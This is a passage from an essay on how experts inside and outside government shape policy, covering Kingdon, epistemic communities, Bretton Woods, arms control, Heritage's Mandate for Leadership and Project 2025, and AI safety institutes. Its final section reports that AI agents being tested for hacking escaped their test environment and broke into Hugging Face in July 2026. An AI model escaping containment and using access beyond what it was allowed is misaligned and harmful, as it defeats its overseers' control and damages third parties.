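Researchers also disagree about the influence of people outside government. In the Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), the political scientist Matt Grossmann relies on historians' judgements of who mattered in major domestic policy changes since 1945. He concludes that policymakers listen to interest groups more than to the public, and notes that researchers have struggled to prove that lobbying money buys influence, especially for groups that want to change existing policy. This last point fits Kingdon's view that interest groups are better at blocking change. Historians have the advantage of knowing what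 was eventually enacted, while Kingdon's respondents described events as they happened.

Kingdon's low score for the media weakens the argument that ideas reach officials through public debate. He found that "the media report what is going on in government, by and large", and seldom affect the agenda independently. *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) lists other studies that found little or no effect, including one in which *The New York Times* followed the Senate's work on three safety laws instead of leading it. But other studies found more influence. Interviews may also miss the slower effect that Hayek had in mind, since an official who absorbed an idea from newspapers twenty years ago is unlikely to mention them.

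Kingdon studied American health and transport policy, which also limits how widely his results apply. An American president fills several thousand posts, so career officials usually stop a few levels below the top of a department. In Britain they reach the top, and they would probably have scored much higher in a similar study there. Health and transport also have many lobbyists and little secrecy, unlike monetary policy or war.

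Kingdon did not study emergencies lasting hours or days, which is the most serious limit on the insider claim. One of the sharper shocks in his transport cases was the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railway in June 1970, and Congress took four months to pass the law that created Amtrak, the national passenger service. People had time to hold hearings and find experts they didn't already know, whereas Johnson chose his targets over lunch in August 1964.

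### From the agenda to the decision

Kingdon distinguished the subjects that officials take seriously from the shorter list they are about to decide on, but his theory did not cover the decision itself. Later researchers have extended it to do so. Herweg and colleagues, for example, split the policy window into an agenda window and a decision window in 2015. Signé describes several revisions of this idea, which differ on what exists at the end of the first stage.

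Herweg and colleagues thought the first stage produces a worked-out proposal. Øvald argued in 2024 that it usually produces only a policy commitment, a promise to do something about the problem. Different people, who are good at building coalitions and bargaining, then take over while the policy's contents are still undecided. Nixon's campaign promise to end the draft fits Øvald's version because it left the terms to be settled later.

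Howlett and colleagues (2015) add that many people can take part while a subject is reaching the agenda. The group shrinks as officials draft a policy, until only those with formal authority are left to decide, and it grows again when the policy is carried out. An outsider like Ellwood has the best chance of influencing policy at the beginning and very little chance in the middle.

Insiders can also make the group smaller on purpose. Johannesson and Qvist (2020), whose work Signé also reviews, describe three ways to do this: controlling who takes part, dividing the subject so that nobody examines the controversial parts closely, and getting decision-makers to commit to one piece at a time before they can see the whole. These methods work best when the procedure is temporary or exceptional, as it often is in a crisis. Michael Bruno's team in Israel used the first method when it kept its plan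 secret from the governor of the central bank.

Which post is most useful to a group therefore depends on what the group lacks. If nobody in government takes its problem seriously, it needs an appointee, a prominent legislator or someone close to one. If officials already accept the problem but are considering the wrong solutions, a career official or a committee aide will usually be more useful, and so may an academic they trust. Getting the chosen proposal past people who can veto it requires someone with political standing, which few specialists have. The same applies to a group placing AI specialists.

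A sudden crisis changes these priorities. The event itself puts the problem on the agenda, so an ally who can attract attention adds less than in normal times. Officials have to choose among proposals that are already available, which should favour the people who keep and draft them. But a few people around the leader also take over the decision, and they can act without the specialists, as they did with the Title 42 border order.

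## Experts inside several governments at once: pollution, money and arms control

Unlike most of the decisions described so far, a treaty needs the consent of several governments, and an official who has persuaded ministers in Paris may know nobody in Algiers. Some researchers think a network of experts who share the same beliefs overcomes this difficulty when its members hold posts in several governments at once. They call such a network an epistemic community.

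The usual definition is that of Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. The members are professionals with recognised expertise, not necessarily in the same discipline, who have four things in common:

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes a problem, and therefore about which policies would help
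- standards for judging evidence
- a policy project on which they use their expertise.

Suppose a biologist, a chemist and a sewage engineer from three countries want people to be able to swim safely in the bay their countries share. They think untreated sewage is the main danger, accept bacteria counts as the test, and all press for treatment plants, so they belong to an epistemic community. According to Haas, members of such a community would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes. An association of hotel owners that wants the same plants doesn't qualify, because it will go on lobbying whatever the water samples show. Economists as a whole don't qualify because they share methods but not values, though a group of Keynesians might.

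### From advice to office

Haas argues that leaders often don't know which policy would serve their country's interests, or even their own. A crisis makes this worse, because established routines stop working and leaders can't tell who their allies will be. Leaders then turn to specialists, who may influence what they want as well as how they pursue it. Some leaders only want a justification for a decision they've already made, or someone to blame if it goes wrong. Haas thinks experts brought in for those reasons can still push policy in a direction the leader didn't intend.

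Specialists who get posts in ministries and international secretariats can keep their influence after the crisis ends. Haas expects that influence to last until a later crisis discredits their advice.

This is a version of the insider claim, except that in Haas's account the crisis itself may bring the experts into government. He is more certain that ideas need people to spread them, writing that ideas "would be sterile without carriers". He also points out that governments often respond differently to the same agreed evidence, and concludes that their response depends on whether the experts gain power in the bureaucracy.

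### The Mediterranean

In 1975 sixteen governments approved the Mediterranean Action Plan, a United Nations programme to protect the sea from pollution. They signed a treaty the following year and in 1980 added a protocol to control land-based pollution from sewage, factories and farms. Several of these countries had recently been at war with one another. Algeria's government had at first suspected that pollution control was a way for rich countries to keep poor ones from industrialising.

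In *Do regimes matter?* (1989), Haas tried to explain why governments complied with the Mediterranean Action Plan and strengthened it. He found the strongest support for the plan where ecologists and their allies had gained influence inside the administration, as in France, Israel, Egypt and eventually Algeria. These governments took more measures at home and pressed for broader rules abroad. Many of the marine scientists were allies of the ecologists rather than full members of their community, because they agreed with them about the pollution but not about everything else.

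Haas considered other explanations for the cooperation. It expanded during the 1970s even as French dominance declined, which suggests that the plan didn't depend on France, the strongest economy on the coast. Pressure from voters can't explain much in Algeria or Egypt, which had no large environmental movements. Policy in both countries changed after the experts had gained influence, which also fits his account.

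The comparison is better than most in this field because it includes governments with and without the experts. It still doesn't settle whether governments hired ecologists because they had already begun to care about pollution. Haas's partial answer is that the United Nations supplied equipment and training to laboratories in the poorer countries, which gave scientists there money, foreign colleagues and standing that their own governments had not given them. But there were also other influences on governments, such as European Community law, which required France to clean up its beaches whatever French ecologists thought.

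Governments had approved the plan before experts gained much influence in several of the ministries that later carried it out, so the agreement helped to create the insiders. Haas later wrote in *The Enduring Relevance of International Regimes* that international agreements in general helped to involve new groups with their own beliefs about causes.

It is less clear how much the sea benefited. Frantzi, in *International environmental regime effectiveness*, calls the plan's effectiveness ambiguous because it depends on one's viewpoint. Haas mainly explained what governments did, and a government can pass laws and attend meetings while its cities still discharge sewage.

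### Planning the postwar monetary system

British and American officials began discussing the postwar economy early in the Second World War and soon reached deadlock. The State Department wanted free trade, while British ministers wanted full employment and were considering keeping the tariff preferences that favoured trade within the empire.

*A World Economy Restored* (Ikenberry, 1992) argues that economists in the American and British treasuries broke the deadlock by moving the talks from trade to money. In December 1941 the American treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, asked Harry Dexter White to plan an international fund to stabilise currencies. White had worked on exchange rates at the Treasury since the mid-1930s and now ran its foreign economic policy. John Maynard Keynes, who had returned to the British Treasury because of the war, was working on his own plan.

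The two men and their colleagues agreed on the main points. They wanted stable exchange rates, currencies that people could freely exchange, and a fund to lend to countries that ran short of foreign money. They also wanted governments to be free to fight unemployment at home, which the gold standard had made difficult. A country on the gold standard that imported too much had to let wages and employment fall until it could pay for its imports. With a loan from the fund, it could adjust more slowly. The proposal gave the Americans an open world economy and let the British keep full employment as a goal.

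In July 1942 White told a British official that the experts should agree among themselves before bringing in policymakers. He was fairly hopeful that they could then win over both administrations, but less hopeful about Congress. British economists also held discussions outside official channels with a study group led by Alvin Hansen and Jacob Viner at the Council on Foreign Relations, a private organisation in New York. Hansen had already visited Britain in the autumn of 1941 with proposals quite unlike the State Department's. The talks led to the agreement that forty-four countries reached at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944, which created the International Monetary Fund.

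The argument that leaders choose experts to suit their own preferences explains some of this. Morgenthau disliked Keynesian budget policy, but he disliked bankers more, so the experts he recruited favoured economic planning. Bankers had more traditional proposals tied to gold, and the economist John Williams wanted to extend a 1936 currency agreement, but neither had much influence on the Treasury. Ikenberry accepts that White, Keynes and their colleagues were not a full epistemic community, because their governments had assembled them and they shared a general outlook rather than a scientific theory. He thinks politicians accepted their ideas mainly because the ideas made new coalitions possible.

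He also says his argument would fail if the leaders had already known what they wanted and hired experts to fill in the details, or if they would have reached much the same settlement without them. President Roosevelt's record gives the argument some support. In 1933 Roosevelt said that a sound domestic economy mattered more to a country than the price of its currency. By 1944 he was telling the Bretton Woods conference that every country's economic health was its neighbours' concern. But the eleven years of depression and war in between could have changed his mind without White.

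American power probably decided more of the terms than the experts' agreement did. Ikenberry himself thinks American power is enough to explain why the postwar economy was open, though not why the rules left so much room for employment policy. The economists' agreement did not extend to the size of the fund. Keynes's plan would have let countries borrow up to about $26 billion in total, much of it in effect from the United States. White proposed $5 billion, and the final figure was $8.8 billion.

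### Arms control thinkers in Washington

In the late 1950s, a group of American physicists, economists and strategists developed the idea that enemies could make nuclear war less likely by agreeing to limit certain weapons, even if both kept large arsenals. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) treats the group as an epistemic community, though it describes several factions with some common ground against their rivals, including people who wanted complete disarmament and people who wanted military superiority.

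The group met at seminars around Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published widely in 1960 and 1961. Several people from these circles joined President Kennedy's administration in 1961. Jerome Wiesner became the president's science adviser, and Carl Kaysen became deputy to McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. Adler thinks such people had unusual influence because leaders had no nuclear war to learn from and had to rely on theories and models.

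One of their smaller proposals, a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, has a history much like the cases in earlier sections. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist, led a government study group that recommended the link in 1961. Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, had been campaigning publicly for one since the previous year. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive, and in June 1963 the governments agreed to set up the link. Schelling had access to government but kept his university job, and Gorkin had shown that the idea could also circulate without an official's help.

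The limit on missile defences took much longer, partly because the idea sounds wrong at first. Suppose country A builds defences that can't stop a full attack but could stop the few missiles country B would have left after A struck first. B can no longer be sure it could retaliate, so it builds more missiles, and in a crisis it has a reason to fire them before they are destroyed. On this argument, both countries are safer if neither has much defence.

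American scientists presented this case to Soviet colleagues in 1964 at one of the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made the argument to Premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, but Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack was not. Formal talks began in 1969, and in May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites with no more than 100 interceptors per site. Adler credits the community with helping to prepare the American agenda and bargaining positions, researching ways to check compliance, and passing the ideas to the Soviet Union.

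By then Richard Nixon was president and most of Kennedy's advisers had left, though Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had taken part in the Harvard and MIT discussions. Nixon had other reasons to sign. In 1969 the Senate had come within one vote of stopping his missile defence programme, so he was giving up something that Congress might have taken away. The Soviet leaders had reason to fear that American defences would turn out better than theirs. The experts' influence is easier to see in the content of the treaty than in the decision to have one. A government worried only about cost or falling behind could have cut its spending or built more without accepting the theory that defences are dangerous.

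### Soviet scientists and a centralised state

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista studied the Soviet side of these contacts. The Soviet state gave outsiders few ways to influence policy, because a handful of people at the top made the important decisions. But a scientist they trusted could get a proposal carried out faster than an American colleague could. Margaret Weir found the same combination in the British Treasury.

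Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, shows how quickly an expert with access to a leader could get an idea adopted. Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. American officials objected that they couldn't verify a test ban. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences, of which Velikhov was a vice-president, agreed to let seismologists working with an American environmental group place instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The seismologists were recording by July. The Soviet military disliked having Americans there, but Gorbachev's support was almost all Velikhov needed to go ahead.

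Evangelista found that this advantage shrank as the Soviet system opened up. Scientists and their foreign friends could reach more officials, but those officials had less power to act. The American thesis *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* covers the next decade, when a network of scientists and strategists supported several joint US-Russian nuclear programmes. Many later faltered, and other writers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests.

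### Power, hindsight and disagreement

Sceptics say that governments listen to experts when the advice suits the powerful. Haas accepts much of this. He says the distribution of power strongly limits how far governments follow expert networks, and he reads Ikenberry's case as showing that agreement among experts matters only on questions "removed from the political whirl". Earlier research had found that informal alliances between officials of different governments weakened as an issue became prominent. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on such networks in a crisis, when the issue is most prominent.

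Haas replies that power leaves a range of outcomes open and experts help choose among them. This seems right about Bretton Woods, where several monetary systems would have suited the United States. The Mediterranean case is stronger evidence for him, because Algeria came to support measures it had once opposed, and no powerful neighbour forced it to.

Another criticism is that researchers notice epistemic communities after they have succeeded. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most later work narrowed the idea to groups of scientists and looked at single cases. Haas had recommended the better method of comparing countries with and without an active community, before and after its arrival, and identifying the outcomes the community had ruled out. His Mediterranean study did some of this, but the work is slow and few researchers have repeated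 it.

Experts with an official role do not always get their way. The International Whaling Commission had a scientific committee, but for years the commission's members set quotas higher than many whale biologists thought safe. In 1982 they voted to suspend all commercial whaling, which the committee had not recommended. The biologists advised the commission throughout, but the whaling industry had more influence in the early years and environmental campaigners had more by the end. Expert agreement can also prevent a deal. Haas cites talks on stabilising commodity prices, which collapsed after new research suggested that cooperation would not benefit both sides.

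Haas concedes that when experts split into factions, politics tends to decide the issue. Adler's account suggests that a community of experts can tolerate a good deal of disagreement if its members agree on the immediate proposal. The arms controllers differed over how many missiles the United States needed, but many could support a limit on missile defences.

Too much agreement may also be a problem, especially once it has become official doctrine. Gallagher argues in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (2019) that analysis based on strategic stability, the arms controllers' central concept, sometimes led to successful negotiations but is now "more of a hindrance than a help". In her view, it treats arms control as mainly a technical matter of adjusting forces so that deterrence works better. If she is right, the lasting influence that Haas describes can keep a framework in use after it stops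 being helpful.

The arms control case has interested people working on artificial intelligence. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued in 2019 that organised communities of experts could help limit military AI, as they had helped limit nuclear weapons. The nuclear case suggests that small groups can have influence, but that group had a specific proposal, and two governments mattered far more than the rest. Limits on military AI may need the consent of more countries, and compliance would be harder to check because satellites can photograph missile sites but not computer programs.

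### One capital or all of them

Keynes's 1919 plan for financing reparations shows how an idea can fail when it has a well-placed advocate in only one of the governments that must agree to it. That April, Keynes was the British Treasury's chief representative at the Paris peace conference. He proposed that Germany and other countries issue bonds, guaranteed largely by the victors, to pay reparations and revive European trade. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, took up the plan and sent it to President Wilson. The American Treasury's advisers disliked it because the United States would have borne much of the risk, and Wilson refused. Keynes resigned in June. Another of his plans at least partly succeeded in 1944, when he had a colleague in Washington who wanted something similar.

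The other failure is the Soviet test moratorium. Velikhov could help to open a test site to foreigners because the Soviet government could do that alone, but an insider in Moscow couldn't stop American tests. The Reagan administration wanted to continue testing and did, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987.

An agreement therefore needs a supporter in every government that can block it, but these supporters don't all have to be experts or to have held a post before the crisis. Most of the forty-four delegations at Bretton Woods had little part in designing the International Monetary Fund. They signed because the United States and Britain had agreed and because they wanted access to the money. Several Mediterranean governments signed the pollution agreement before ecologists had much standing in their ministries.

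Insiders become more important when each government has to do a lot of work at home. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty mostly required the two countries not to build missile defences, and each could check on the other by satellite. Cleaning up the Mediterranean required every government to build treatment plants, inspect factories and find the money year after year, so it mattered much more whether someone in the ministry understood the problem and wanted to solve it. A group seeking an international agreement could reasonably begin with the one or two governments whose refusal would block it. If the agreement requires costly work at home, the group will eventually need people inside the other governments too, and the agreement may help put them there.

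## Think tanks and staffing programmes as substitutes for permanent posts

A group that wants its ideas ready for the next crisis doesn't have to keep people in government permanently. It can pay experts at a research institute to write proposals, keep a list of people willing to take government jobs, and supply the proposals and the people when a friendly leader wins an election or an emergency makes ministers look for help. A programme that recruits, trains and places people for these jobs is called a personnel pipeline.

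A think tank or staffing programme usually costs its backers more than a permanent post. The government pays a career official's salary, but a think tank has to support its own people for as long as their side is out of power. Those people are freer to write what they think than a Treasury official, who can't publish a plan to break up the Treasury. But anyone who hopes for a job under the next president also has reason to be careful.

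Whether outsiders or career officials can act faster depends on the occasion. After an election, a new team can arrive with its orders already drafted. In an emergency halfway through a term, a career official can start work immediately, while an outsider may wait weeks for a security clearance or months for Senate confirmation. A think tank, like career officials, survives a change of government, but it may wait years for another chance.

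### Mandate for Leadership

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, spent 1980 preparing a detailed programme for the next administration. According to *Mandate for Leadership* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Heritage approached both presidential campaigns, but only Ronald Reagan's replied. In July Reagan's aide Edwin Meese attended a dinner for the project's team leaders and endorsed the project, so Heritage had a contact in the future government four months before the election.

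The finished *Mandate for Leadership* (1981) had 20 volumes, about 3,000 pages and more than 2,000 recommendations. It reached Reagan's desk at the end of his first week in office. His budget director, David Stockman, said it had let the administration "hit the ground running" (Education Week, 1981). Heritage's president, Edwin Feulner, said the authors "knew how bills are put together" (White, 1981, *Heritage Provides Conservative Blueprint for Education Policy*). The main author of the education proposals already worked in Congress, as an aide to Senator Orrin Hatch.

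Heritage has published different figures for how much of the book Reagan used. The Heritage Foundation's *REAGAN AND HERITAGE* says nearly two-thirds was "adopted or attempted". Kay James, a later president of Heritage, put it at nearly half in the first year, according to *The Heritage Foundation Releases New 'Mandate for Leadership'* (del Guidice, 2020). Heritage was less satisfied at the time. In a draft report card, it gave Reagan 58 per cent on its 29 education recommendations and said his administration "should and could have accomplished more", according to Education Week's *Reagan Given Passing Grade By Conservative Think tank* (1981).

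These figures are weak evidence of influence. Heritage was grading the effect of its own work, and it counted attempts as well as adoptions. According to Heritage's *A Timeline of Heritage Successes*, the 64 per cent it reported in 2018 for Donald Trump's first year included proposals in his budget, which Congress could ignore, and others that were only "under consideration". Counting recommendations also gives a change to a grant form the same weight as a tax cut. Reagan had promised to abolish the Education Department, but it was still open when he left office.

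Even a perfect count of the adopted proposals would not show what Reagan would have done without the book. He had campaigned for lower taxes, more defence spending and less regulation, so any competent group of conservatives would have recommended many things he was going to do anyway. A more useful count would leave out everything he had already promised.

### Project 2025

The Heritage Foundation says about 70 of its former employees worked on Trump's first transition or in his first administration. Some conservatives still felt unprepared. In *Project 2025*, an article published by Heritage, Chretien complained that the right had long been "outgunned and outmatched" at the practical work of governing.

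The Heritage Foundation and its allies therefore prepared people as well as proposals for the next Republican president. Tangle's *Following up on Project 2025* lists the project's four parts: a 30-chapter policy book, a database of possible staff, a training course called the Presidential Administration Academy, and a playbook for the first 180 days. The project's reported budget was about $22 million. The book, a new edition of Heritage's *Mandate for Leadership*, came out in April 2023, nineteen months before the election.

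*Mandate for Leadership*, Project 2025's policy book, was largely the work of insiders. The Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors political appointments, found that former Trump officials wrote all or part of 25 of its 30 chapters, counting one nominee whom the Senate never confirmed.

Project 2025 became so unpopular during the 2024 campaign that Trump denied having anything to do with it. ABC News' *Russell Vought, a Project 2025 architect, is ready to shock Washington* reports that Trump's campaign said the project's "demise would be greatly welcomed", and that its director, Paul Dans, stepped down the same day. The head of Trump's transition team said the new administration would not hire anyone connected with the project.

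That promise did not last. By September 2025, eight of the 40 named authors were working or consulting for federal agencies or had received appointments from Trump, according to FactCheck.org's *Trump, Project 2025 and the Dismantling of the Administrative State* (2025). The best-known authors given or offered posts were:

| Author | Subject of chapter | Earlier federal post | Post from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
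| **Russell Vought** | Executive Office of the President | Budget director | Budget director |
| **Peter Navarro** | Trade | White House trade adviser | Senior counselor for trade |
| **Brendan Carr** | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | FCC commissioner | FCC chairman |
| **Adam Candeub** | Federal Trade Commission | Commerce Department official | FCC general counsel |
| **Lindsey Burke** | Education | None | Education Department official |
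| **Jonathan Berry** | Labor | Labor Department official | Nominated as the department's solicitor |

People the book lists only as contributors also got senior posts, including Tom Homan, in charge of border policy, and John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA. Appointments continued into late 2026, when Trump nominated a co-author as the Interior Department's watchdog, according to the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism's *Project 2025 December 1st Update* (2026).

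Trump already knew most of these people. He would probably have given Vought his old job back even if Heritage had never published anything, and Carr was already a commissioner when he wrote his chapter. The database and training course may have made more difference to junior posts, because a new administration has to fill thousands of them and the president has never met the candidates. But the published counts mostly cover authors and contributors, so they provide little evidence on this.

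Schedule F shows how a staffing pipeline can preserve a plan between governments. In October 2020 Trump signed an order creating this category of federal jobs, which have weaker protection against dismissal. Dans was then working at the government's personnel office, which issued the guidelines for the order. Biden cancelled the order in January 2021. Dans co-wrote the chapter that called for Schedule F's return, and Trump revived it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The personnel office took another year to issue the final rule, which could affect about 50,000 posts.

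### How much of Project 2025 the government adopted

The Center for Progressive Reform's *One Year of Project 2025* reports that the administration had started or completed 283 of 532 recommended actions (53 per cent) within a year. The Center, which opposes the plan, counted only domestic measures that the executive branch could take itself. In August 2026 the volunteer-run Project 2025 Tracker listed 141 of its 321 objectives as done and 70 as in progress. Bloomberg Law's *Over Half of Project 2025 Now in Place, Heritage Foundation Says* (2026) reports that Heritage also claimed 53 per cent in a June fundraising email.

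Heritage and its critics both had reason to prefer a high number, Heritage to attract donations and its critics to warn people, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The trackers' standard for what counts as done can also be loose. The volunteers marked the repeal of the Corporate Transparency Act as complete after the Treasury stopped collecting data from American companies, although this ended enforcement without repealing the law. They also marked a reduction of American forces in Europe as complete after the withdrawal of 5,000 troops from Germany and some from Romania.

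Like Reagan, Trump had independently promised some of the measures, such as closing the Education Department and ending diversity programmes. When he disagreed with the book, he usually got his way. The book recommended using an 1873 law to stop people from posting abortion drugs, but Trump said before the election that he would not. Navarro's chapter called for a ban on TikTok, and Navarro was working in the White House, but Trump delayed enforcing a law that required a ban while he looked for a buyer. According to Axios' *Trump enacted dozens of Project 2025 goals. Here's what's left* (2026), the White House also backed away from abolishing Head Start, a programme for young children from poor families, after an early budget draft had proposed it.

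Sometimes the administration went further than the book proposed. The book called for a system for updating the 2009 finding on which much American climate regulation rested, but in February 2026 the government revoked the finding. Legal Planet's *Project 2025 Was Awful. Trump Has Been Worse* (2026) makes the same point about other environmental policies. The book also proposed shrinking and redirecting the foreign aid agency, USAID, rather than closing it. The volunteer tracker gives USAID a perfect score, although Max Primorac, who wrote that chapter, did not get a post running the agency.

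Project 2025's book printed Navarro's case for tariffs alongside another author's case for free trade. A government could have followed either and claimed to be carrying out the project. Trump had favoured tariffs for decades, so his preference explains the choice better than the book does.

The Insider, a Russian news outlet, argues that shared views can't explain how much of the plan the administration adopted, because the people who wrote it were carrying it out. But a president who shared the authors' views would also have been likely to hire them. The authors' influence is more plausible on details that Trump had little reason to think about. For example, the book called for guidance to bring the Justice Department's litigation into line with the president's agenda, and in June 2025 the department told its civil lawyers to use their powers to advance his policy objectives. A better test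 than the overall adoption rate would be to compare chapters whose authors took charge of the relevant agency with chapters whose authors stayed outside.

### The Project for the New American Century

Unlike Heritage, the Project for the New American Century had no staff database or training course. William Kristol and Robert Kagan founded it in Washington in 1997 to campaign for a more assertive foreign policy. On 26 January 1998 it sent President Clinton a letter urging the United States to seek regime change in Iraq.

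Eighteen people signed, and by 11 September 2001 nine of them held full-time posts under President George W. Bush. Donald Rumsfeld was defence secretary, with Paul Wolfowitz as his deputy and Peter Rodman as an assistant secretary. Richard Armitage, John Bolton and Paula Dobriansky had senior posts in the State Department, Elliott Abrams and Zalmay Khalilzad worked on the National Security Council staff, and Robert Zoellick was the trade representative. Carnegie Endowment (2003) also lists Richard Perle among the officials, but he chaired a Pentagon advisory board, which was not a full-time post.

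People still disagree about how much the Project for the New American Century contributed to the United States' invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Militarist Monitor's *Project for the New American Century* cites two scholars who argued that the group had almost single-handedly "developed, sold, enacted, and justified" the war. Militarist Monitor, itself critical of the group, considers this an exaggeration but calls the group arguably the most effective advocate of neoconservative ideas in those years.

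The timing counts against the stronger version. The signatories had been in office for months before the 11 September attacks without getting an invasion. Days after the attacks, Wolfowitz argued for striking Iraq, but Bush decided to deal with Afghanistan first. Neither Bush nor Vice President Dick Cheney had signed the 1998 letter, though Cheney had signed the group's founding statement. Armitage had signed the letter but later shared many of Secretary of State Colin Powell's doubts about the war.

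Bush may also have wanted to remove Saddam Hussein before anyone persuaded him. Paul O'Neill, his first treasury secretary, said the administration was planning Saddam's removal months before the September 11 attacks. Scoop's *O'Neill's Claims Against Bush Supported By 1998 'War' Letters to Clinton* treats the letter to Clinton as confirmation, but private citizens wrote it, and it can't show what Bush intended three years later. It is at least as likely that officials who already wanted the war encouraged the planning.

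The letter also set out only an aim, without a plan for invading or governing Iraq, so it was not a prepared idea. Its aim became official policy in October 1998, when Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act and Clinton signed it. This happened while the signatories were out of office, but the act only supported Iraqi opposition groups. The posts they later held probably mattered more after 11 September, when they could keep raising Iraq with a president who had become much more willing to use force.

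### Groups that never enter government

Most organisations that lobby the European Commission will never run one of its departments. The Commission proposes most European Union laws, so a group that can't persuade the Commission to take up an issue has little chance of changing the law.

Stevens, in *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*, examined 56 issues using 818 media articles and interviews with 148 interest group representatives and 37 Commission officials who worked on the European Green Deal, the EU's environmental programme. Interviewers asked each official for one issue that had reached the agenda and one that the Commission had considered but dropped. Stevens measured influence by whether the Commission's agenda matched what a group wanted, and by whether groups thought they had been influential.

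Citizen groups, such as environmental and consumer organisations, had more influence on the agenda than business groups, but only when they attracted media attention. Stevens thinks this is because they can tell the Commission what the public wants, whereas businesses tend to offer technical expertise. In an earlier analysis of the same interviews, groups that mainly offered evidence of public support had an estimated 75 per cent chance of getting the outcome they wanted on heavily reported issues, compared with 44 per cent for groups that mainly offered expertise. On issues with little coverage, the estimates were 60 and 40 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

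A match between a group's wishes and the Commission's agenda doesn't prove that the group influenced the agenda, since the Commission may have acted on a popular issue anyway. Another researcher, Marcel Hanegraaff, monitored lobbyists' contacts with the Commission and found that multinational companies were especially influential in setting the agenda, according to the Amsterdam Centre for European Studies (2021). The two studies used different evidence, and contacts may be a better measure of access than of results.

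The citizen groups' success also concerns only the agenda. Stevens argues in *Lobbying Across Policy Stages* (2024) that political pressure works best when the Commission is choosing priorities, and associates lobbying based on expertise with the stage when it develops a policy. This fits Kingdon's distinction between agendas and alternatives. A campaign can make officials take up deforestation without having much say over the regulation they write. The groups in the study also dealt directly with officials, so the results don't show what happens to organisations with no contacts.

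### When the other side wins

One objection to a pipeline is that it works only when its side wins. Heritage published another edition of *Mandate for Leadership* in July 2020, and Trump lost the election that November. Democrats have their own pipelines, including the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the party that supplied ideas and staff to Barack Obama's administration. If the parties alternate in power, each pipeline will be shut out of government for long periods, and a crisis may come during one of them.

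A staffing programme can also lose influence within its own party. The America First Policy Institute, which former Trump advisers founded after his 2020 defeat, attracted much less hostility than Heritage's Project 2025 during the 2024 campaign. Its leaders and associates then took more of the top posts than Project 2025's did, including attorney general and secretary of education. Heritage later lost senior staff to an organisation founded by former vice president Mike Pence.

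A think tank or staffing programme can serve several parties. Argentina's Fundación Mediterránea kept people close to both main candidates in 1989, and some AI fellowships place people with both American parties. This protects a programme when one party loses an election, but it makes it harder to promote a particular plan. A president who values loyalty may distrust people from an institute that also helps opponents, and the institute may have to avoid taking sides on disputed questions. Serving several parties is therefore easier for a programme that supplies expertise than for one that wants the government to adopt a finished text.

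Permanent posts avoid much of this difficulty, but in the United States they have become less secure. More than 200,000 federal employees had lost their jobs or agreed to leave by late September 2025, and Schedule F's successor will make it easier to dismiss people from many of the remaining policy posts. An organisation can still reasonably expect a specialist it places in the British civil service to remain after a change of government, but it can no longer assume that one placed in an American agency will remain under the next president.

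## AI specialists inside governments since 2023

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. By then, several governments had spent three years recruiting people who understood this kind of risk. The break-in can therefore test the claim that prepared ideas need insiders in a way that famous reforms can't, because the specialists' posts already existed and the case wasn't chosen on the basis that a reform had followed.

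### Where the specialists work

Britain moved first, in April 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth as chairman. Hogarth was a technology investor who had just published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slower race to build powerful AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Sunak had decided on the project before he hired Hogarth, as the leaders-choose argument predicts.

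The United States announced a similar institute in November 2023 and put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Donald Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

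The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to help enforce the EU's AI Act. China divides the work among several ministries and research institutes. Its most important regulator for chatbots is the Cyberspace Administration, which since August 2023 has required companies to register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. A network of Chinese universities and laboratories, formed in early 2025, deals with foreign safety institutes but has no authority over companies.

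| Body | Size | Power over developers | Distance from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK AI Security Institute** | Over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | None; tests models by agreement | In the science department; its technology chief became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025 |
| **US CAISSI** | $10 million a year | None; tests models by agreement | In the Commerce Department, but informally reporting to a White House office by November 2026 |
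| **EU AI Office** | Over 125 staff in 2025 | Since August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their makers | In the Commission's digital department |
| **Cyberspace Administration of China** | Number of AI specialists not public | Registration and security assessments | Doubles as the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs |

The British institute probably has the strongest technical team of the four, but a developer can refuse to let it test a model. The European office has legal powers but is further from the people who run governments.

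### Who wrote Executive Order 14110

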